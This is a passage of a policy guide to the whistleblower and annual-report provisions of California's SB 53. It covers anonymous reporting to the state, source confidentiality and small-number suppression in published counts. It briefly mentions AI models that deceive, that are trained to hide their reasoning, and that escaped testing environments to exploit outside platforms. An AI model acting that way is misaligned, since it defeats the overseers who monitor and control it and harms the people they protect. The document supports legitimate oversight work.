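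She should also write from memory. If she reopens the test page to check a date, her name will appear again in the log that the company will search. If she isn't sure of the day, she should write "mid-April", though this gives the investigator a less precise date.

The same office suggests meeting in person or using the Postal Service for confidential contact. It warns that stronger tools for hiding a person's identity take substantial resources and technical skill. A letter is simpler, but the recipient can't ask follow-up questions if it gives no contact details.

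An insider can leave a letter unsigned and still be able to prove later that she wrote it. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) tells staff to ask anonymous sources who contact them again for proof that they are the same source, such as an agreed code or phrase. An insider in California could end her letter with four random words and keep a copy at home. If she later phones the Attorney General's office, giving those words will show that she is the author. They could also help her prove in a retaliation case that the report was hers.

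### Whether to complain internally, and when to see a lawyer

A manager who receives a complaint about the missing test might order someone to run it. If the manager doesn't, the complaint gives investigators evidence that managers knew, and SB 53 protects a covered employee who makes it.

However, an open complaint makes the employee a suspect if the state later asks questions. In the earlier example, if the evaluator had stayed silent while the other two objected, her chance of being the author would have been about 2 percent instead of 16. A complaint also gives the company time to run the test late or prepare an excuse before the state asks for records.

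It might also make the state less willing to step in. The NRC generally does not treat a problem as an allegation if the plant has already entered it in its system for correcting problems, unless the worker can explain why the company's response is inadequate. SB 53 has no such rule, but an investigator could reasonably ask why the state should act before the company has finished its review. An insider who has already complained to the company should therefore explain how it responded, even though few people may know that.

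An employee who wants to stay unidentified and has not yet objected at work should usually report to the state first. Someone who has already objected should keep a note at home of when she did so and whom she told, so that her lawyer can demand her email later.

The best time to see a lawyer is before complaining to a manager or handling any documents. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises House staff to communicate through a whistleblower's lawyer whenever possible. This gives investigators slower, second-hand answers, but the lawyer can stop the whistleblower from volunteering a detail that identifies her. She should not rely on telling an investigator something "off the record". The NRC instructs its inspectors to warn people that it may use anything they say off the record for any official purpose, and she should assume that California's officials could do the same.

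### How an office can investigate without repeating the tip

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that House offices ask the employer for documents directly, but not so specifically that the employer could trace the request to the whistleblower.

The Attorney General could do this by asking for whole classes of records. If the company has released five models to staff and promises eight tests for each, he could demand the plans, results and approvals for all 40 tests. That demand is broad but clear, so a court would probably not find it too indefinite. The company's security staff could not tell from it which test interested him, but managers who know that the company skipped only one could still guess. His lawyers would also have far more to read.

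The Attorney General could also send the same questions to every large developer, so that each company would have an explanation for them other than an insider's report. The Ombuds' advice concerns a single employer, but the Attorney General can ask a company for records without suspecting it. Questioning every developer would take more time and impose costs on companies that nobody has accused, and it would fail if the questions used one company's internal vocabulary.

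Waiting to contact the company can also help. NRC staff generally do not discuss an allegation with the company until a review board has met. They also make reasonable efforts to tell a source whose identity they know before they ask the company for information, so that she can object. California's offices could adopt that practice, and a delay would also put time between the subpoena and the argument that preceded the report. They could then send their questions after the company's next summary of internal-use risks, when questions about testing would seem routine.

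When investigators write to the company, they should not copy the reporter's words. Under the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), staff reword a concern as necessary to protect the source before sending it to the company. The letter must give the company enough detail to evaluate the problem without letting it identify the source. If the letter cannot do both, the agency generally does not send it unless the source agrees. Its inspectors can look into the problem themselves, normally without acknowledging that anyone complained.

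The NRC also tells the company who it expects to review the matter and how widely it expects the letter to circulate. California's Attorney General could ask a developer to let only outside lawyers handle a subpoena. The developer might refuse, since it does not need a license from him the way a nuclear plant needs one from the NRC.

Office staff can keep names apart from allegations. NRC staff can find an allegation file only by its number, and they remove the source's name from documents, when practical, before passing them to colleagues. The NRC also forbids inspectors to bring documents that might reveal who complained. In California, the clerk who opens a letter could give it a number and lock away the page with the name. The lawyer checking the framework doesn't need to know who wrote, and can send questions through the clerk. Withholding the name slows the investigation a little and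 could lead the lawyer to misjudge how the reporter knows what she claims.

The offices should also control and log access to reports. An NRC coordinator or senior official must authorize copies of documents that could identify a source, and the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends tracking paper copies and removable drives in transit. California's offices could record everyone who opens an electronic file. A log can discourage staff from opening files out of curiosity and help the office find out what happened after a leak.

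If NRC staff accidentally release a source's name, the NRC requires them to report the release internally within an hour. They must also contact the source as soon as possible, apologize and try to get the information back. SB 53 does not require either California office to tell a person who filed a report that it has revealed her identity.

Keeping a source confidential also takes trained staff. The National Whistleblower Center cautions that an office may fail to do so even when its staff do their best, partly because their expertise varies. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures* has each House office assign one manager to oversee whistleblower matters and train everyone authorized to work on them.

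California received similar advice before SB 53 passed. Bullock and Arnold's comments to the state's expert panel, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommended a secure hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on their disclosures. They warned that without these, there might be no clear chain of command and the state might overlook critical information.

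### Where these precautions fail

If only two people know a fact, no wording can hide that it came from one of them. Suppose only the evaluator and one colleague saw the power grid trial. Any question about the trial will point to the two of them, and if the colleague didn't write to the state, he will know that the evaluator did.

A request for all cyberattack tests might produce the trial's results without singling out the trial. If the company doesn't hand them over, investigators have to ask about the trial or give up on it. The NRC generally would not ask the company about it without the source's agreement, but it makes an exception for an immediate and significant threat to public safety. California's Attorney General would probably make the same exception for a danger that could kill more than 50 people. The evaluator should assume this when she decides whether to include the trial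 in her report.

Making the report vaguer can leave investigators with nothing to check. "The company is careless about cyber risks" could have come from any of a company's 4,000 employees, but it gives the Attorney General no record to request. A report is probably specific enough if a lawyer who has never worked in AI could draft a subpoena from it.

The NRC accepts anonymous tips, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* says the agency prefers to know who sent them, partly so that its staff can check that they understand the problem before sending inspectors.

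### When it is safer to be known

If a company traces an anonymous report, the employee who wrote it can end up worse off than if she had reported openly. To show likely retaliation, a nuclear worker must give the NRC facts indicating that the people who punished her knew about her report or other protected activity. An AI employee in California faces a similar difficulty.

She can remove that difficulty by having her lawyer tell the company in writing that she has reported to the Attorney General. The company could no longer claim it didn't know, and its lawyers would probably warn managers that any action against her could lead to a lawsuit.

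The drawback is that she is then certain to be exposed, rather than only at risk of it. Legal protection is also slow. Luskin expects SB 53's many qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive, and notes that the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages. Legal protection does little about a future employer who quietly decides not to hire her.

Signing a report and telling the company about it both make the most sense for a covered employee who has already objected. She could instead sign her report to the state without telling the company, and have her lawyer prepare a letter to send if managers start looking for the source. Contractors have no protection from retaliation, so they should not tell the company.

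## Reading the annual reports due from 2027

From 2027, the Attorney General and OES must each produce a yearly report on what they have reviewed under SB 53. These will be the first official figures on whether insiders are using the law. The numbers will probably be small, which makes them hard to interpret and means a company can learn from them that one of its employees wrote to the state.

### What the two reports must contain

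California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to give "anonymized and aggregated information" each year about the reports from covered employees he has reviewed since his previous annual report. Section 22757.13(g) places a parallel duty on OES, but for critical safety incidents. If three employees report the same event, the Attorney General has three reports to count and OES has one incident.

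SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", or require either office to publish a total, a breakdown by topic or an account of how it responded. A single page stating that the Attorney General had reviewed several reports about safety frameworks would arguably comply.

The deadline for the reports is also loose. The Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" January 1, 2027, but the two offices only have to report "beginning" on that date, so an office that published that autumn would not clearly be late. The first reports should cover the period from January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect, because there is no earlier report.

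Both offices must send their reports to the Governor and the Legislature. Under Government Code section 9795, they must send copies to the officers of both houses and to the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyer, with a summary of no more than a page. The Legislative Counsel publishes a list of the reports but does not have to provide copies, and can refer people to the agency or the State Library.

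The annual reports should be public, though perhaps not easy to find. SB 53 does not require either office to post its report online. If an office doesn't post its report, anyone could request it, because the public records exemption covers insiders' reports but not the offices' summaries of them. In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, OES's duty refers to "Section 9795" without naming the Government Code, which is almost certainly a drafting slip, since the Attorney General's version names it.

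By early December 2026, neither office appeared to have issued an annual report or announced a format for one. The Cal OES page that leads to the reporting portal does not mention the annual report.

### What each office must leave out

| Information that would compromise or break | Attorney General | OES |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's trade secrets | Must leave out | Must leave out |
| A developer's cybersecurity | Must leave out | Must leave out |
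| A covered employee's confidentiality | Must leave out | Not listed |
| Public safety | Must leave out | Must leave out |
| National security | Must leave out | Must leave out |
| Any other federal or state law | Must leave out | Must leave out |

Legislators may have left employees off OES's list because they expected companies to file most incident reports. But members of the public, including employees, can use the same portal.

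OES must still anonymize what it publishes. That could mean removing the developer's name, the reporter's name or both, though removing the developer's name is the more obvious reading in a report about incidents. An employee could also argue that the need-to-know rule for reports on internal use is a state law prohibiting publication, but that rule may not cover insiders' reports.

The omission matters most when a company has kept an incident to itself. Suppose the billing engineer finds a file about a deceptive model that his company has not reported, and he writes to OES through the portal. OES later publishes that it reviewed one incident of deception. If the company knows of no similar incident elsewhere, it will suspect that the incident is its own and that someone else reported it. It can then check its records to see who opened the file.

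The Attorney General's stricter duty also needs interpreting. He must leave out information that "would compromise" a covered employee's confidentiality. If he removed only names, he could still publish a detail that identifies the employee to her manager, even if it would mean nothing to a journalist. No court has decided whether he must also consider what the employer already knows, but the better reading is that he must, because the employer is the one who can retaliate.

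### What the counts will miss

The Attorney General counts an insider's report only after reviewing it, and he has no deadline for the review. If a letter arrives in November 2026 but a lawyer doesn't read it until February 2027, after the first annual report comes out in January, the letter belongs in the second annual report, which comes out more than a year after the insider sent the letter.

The duty does not extend to reports from people who are not covered employees. The billing engineer's letter about a missed deadline would not count, however serious, and neither would a contractor's. An unsigned letter is a borderline case, because the office may be unable to tell whether its author is covered.

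The figure will also exclude concerns that covered employees raised only with a manager, a federal agency or the company's anonymous process. It may not include their letters alleging that a developer broke another law, such as the unfair competition law, because those letters do not clearly fall under SB 53's whistleblower sections.

OES's figures have different gaps:

- It can ignore incident reports from the public, so an incident that only an employee reported may never appear.
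- It counts critical safety incidents, so an event that it considers below the threshold, such as the Hugging Face break-in, should not appear.
- Its duty does not extend to the risk summaries that large developers send it.
- SB 53 lets OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if that rule does not require anyone to tell California. If OES ever designates such a rule, incidents could disappear from its count.

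Another gap is that developers do not have to report incidents involving models below the law's computing threshold, although they can. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even though U.S. government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American ones.

Both offices must also leave out trade secrets. A count of reports is hardly a trade secret, but a report's topic might be. If an employee reports that a new training method makes models hide their reasoning, the company could argue that the method is confidential. The office might then describe the report as "a concern about model training" or leave it out.

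SB 53 does not require the offices to disclose that they left something out of their annual reports. By contrast, according to the text on LegiScan, a developer that blacks out part of a published framework must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The offices could voluntarily do the same.

### Why a zero would be hard to interpret

If the Attorney General reported zero, covered employees may have seen nothing worth reporting. Or they may have seen problems and told nobody, or told someone else, or their letters may still have been waiting in the Public Inquiry Unit.

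Insiders may stay silent, because very few of those the AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed trusted the government to act on reports. One said they would not try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. That obstacle remains, because the Attorney General has not published a form or a named contact for SB 53 reports.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how little a zero would prove. Suppose five covered employees in a year each learn of something they could report. Each has a 20 percent chance of writing to the Attorney General, and he reviews 80 percent of letters before his annual report. The chance that any one problem ends up in the count is 20 percent of 80 percent, or 16 percent. The chance that none of the five does is:

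(1 − 0.16)⁵ = 42 percent

A reader who initially thinks that five hidden problems and no problems are equally likely should put the chance of no problems at about 70 percent after seeing a zero in an annual report. A zero is therefore some evidence of safety, but far from proof.

A count of zero from OES would be even weaker evidence, because the law requires companies to report so little. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that advocates want the law to cover more events like the recent hackings. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. OES could still truthfully report that it reviewed no critical safety incidents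 in the same year.

Later figures may be hard to compare with the first. The recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 would expand incident reporting. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills until December 7. If such a bill passed, the counts could rise sharply because more people and events would qualify, even if AI had not become more dangerous.

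### How many developers the reports will cover

A number in an annual report reveals more when it could refer to only a few companies. California does not publish a list of the developers that SB 53 covers.

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found two publicly known frontier developers, only one of them large. Published safety frameworks suggest there are more now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have all published a framework for managing severe risks from their most capable models. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a lab owned by a rich company can count as large even if it earns little itself. All eight probably pass the $500 million threshold on that basis.

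Eight is probably too high a count of large frontier developers, though. Many companies wrote these frameworks under voluntary commitments before SB 53 existed, so having one does not mean a company has trained a model above the computing threshold. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which compete to build the most powerful models, are the most likely to have crossed it. A reasonable estimate is five to eight, with five more likely than eight.

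The number of companies the law covers may become clearer. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether people outside a company can check that the law covers that company. For now, readers of the annual reports will have to guess how many companies the figures describe.

### From a table to a person

Suppose there are eight developers, and the Attorney General has reviewed nine reports from covered employees. His internal table might look like this, with all figures invented.

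| Developer | Framework not followed | False statement | Cyberattack danger | Weapons danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F, G and H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Replacing company names with letters would not be enough to anonymize the table. A company that had received one subpoena about a skipped test and one set of questions about nerve agents would recognize its own row.

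He might publish only the bottom row, which gives totals by topic. Most of the companies can learn little from it, but the single report about a weapons danger is a problem. That report came from the nerve agent tester at Developer B.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. B's managers can see from these summaries that only B and one other company found that a model gave serious help with weapons that year. Six people at each company saw the results. If nobody had complained to a manager, each of the 12 would be equally likely to have written to the state, and the chance that it was the tester would be about 8 percent.

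**What the company knows about its own complaints.** The tester did complain to her manager. As in the earlier example, assume that someone who has objected is ten times as likely to report as a colleague who hasn't. B does not know about any objections at the other company, so it counts those six people equally. The chance that the tester wrote the report is then:

10 ÷ (10 + 5 + 6) = 48 percent

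B might not have known that any report about weapons existed until the Attorney General published his table. The table gave B a reason to look for the author and, together with the complaint, an obvious suspect.

The company's anonymous process could have a similar effect, since officers and directors see the complaints. If they read a complaint about weapons in the spring, then see a count of one in the Attorney General's report the following January, they could reasonably connect the two. They would still need to work out who wrote the internal complaint.

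The annual reports cover separate periods, but an office might add a running total. If the Attorney General's first annual report gives a total of nine insider reports and the second gives "ten since the law took effect", anyone can subtract and learn that the office reviewed one in the second year.

Suppose the single report counted is the safety evaluator's letter about a skipped cyberattack test, and her company received a subpoena that year. The company may assume that the letter prompted the subpoena. It can then rule out everyone who is not a covered employee, because the Attorney General's report counts only covered employees' reports. In the earlier calculation, that raised each objector's chance of being the source from 16 to 21 percent. The assumption could be wrong, since a contractor's letter might have led to the subpoena without being counted.

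If a company receives a subpoena in a year when the Attorney General reports no letters from covered employees, it may suspect a contractor or an employee outside the safety team. These workers have weaker protection from retaliation or none.

### Hiding small numbers, and what that costs

Statistical agencies deal with this problem by withholding low counts or merging them with others, which is called small-number suppression. If the Attorney General withheld any count below five, the counts for all four topics in the bottom row would disappear, leaving only the total of nine.

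He could publish more by merging topics. The two kinds of violation add up to six reports, which he can publish, and the two kinds of danger add up to three, which he cannot. But if he also publishes the total of nine, a reader can subtract six and recover the hidden three, so he has to hide either the total or the violations as well. Statisticians call this complementary suppression, and it is the step people most often forget.

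The Attorney General also has to treat a zero like any other low count. If his office withholds counts from one to four but prints zeros, readers can tell that every blank cell stands for at least one report.

| What he publishes | What Developer B can learn | What legislators cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Four topics: 4, 2, 2, 1 | One weapons report exists, with a 48 percent chance that the tester wrote it | Which companies the reports concern |
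| Two merged topics: violations 6, dangers 3 | Insiders reported three dangers, which may or may not include weapons | Whether the dangers involved weapons or hacking |
| Total only: 9 | Insiders somewhere are reporting | Whether anyone reported a danger |
| "Fewer than 11" | Almost nothing, since the figure could be zero | Whether anyone is using the law |

For this table, the total alone is the best choice because it shows that the law is working to some extent without giving B's managers a topic to investigate. It would be a bad choice if the total were one.

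Legislators cannot learn from any of the four versions that Developer A accounts for four of the nine reports, which may be the most important fact in the table. Saying that one company drew almost half of the reports would not name A, but A's managers might recognize their company from the questions they had received and start looking for the people who reported it. The Attorney General can act on the pattern, and he can tell legislators about it in confidence, since SB 53 lets him send them the reports.

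Suppression also weakens the evidence that SB 53 was meant to produce. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A legislator deciding whether to protect contractors would want to know what covered employees have reported, and a count of "fewer than 11" does not help her. One of the report's co-authors now works at OES, so the office has at least one person familiar with the problem.

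### Comparing health statistics and the SEC

California has detailed guidance on publishing small numbers, but it was written for health data. The California Health and Human Services Agency's guidelines on de-identifying data generally treat a count as low-risk if it is at least 11 and describes people from a population of more than 20,000. Officials need to look more closely at tables that fail this test and may have to mask some figures.

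The guidelines do not bind the Attorney General when he reports on whistleblowers, and their thresholds suit these reports poorly. Eight developers with 150 covered employees each would have only 1,200 in all, so even a count of 11 would fail the population test. Health officials worry that a neighbor or a journalist will recognize a patient, but an AI company can compare a table with its own page logs, meeting invitations and complaints, so a minimum of 11 may protect an insider less than it protects a patient.

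The guidelines' method is still useful because it starts with how many people a number could refer to. A count of one usually identifies nobody among 40 million Californians, but it nearly identifies the person if only 12 people saw a test result.

This also explains why the SEC can publish much more. Its whistleblower office reported about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, broken down by type of allegation and by state or country of origin. Some countries account for only one tip. The SEC can publish those counts because a single tip from a country of several million people could have come from almost anyone there and concern any of thousands of companies. If California used the same format for five to eight developers, most cells would hold a zero or a one.

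The SEC's figures also show why reports and reporters should be counted separately. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. On California's much smaller scale, five letters from one employee could make up most of the Attorney General's total. The Attorney General could avoid misleading readers by stating that the figure counts reports and that one person may have sent several.

Each office could publish some of the most useful information without exposing anyone: how long it usually takes to review a report, whether it has a secure way to receive documents, and whether any reports were still waiting at the end of the year. Knowing whether reports were still waiting would make a count of zero reports much easier to interpret. The Attorney General could also explain that his figure excludes contractors and employees who are not covered, since few readers will know who is covered.

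An insider can use her letter to ask the Attorney General not to mention her topic in the annual report, and to explain how few people at the company knew about it. SB 53 does not require him to grant this request, but it does require him to leave out anything that would compromise her confidentiality. Without that explanation, his staff may not realize that even a phrase as general as "weapons danger" would do so.
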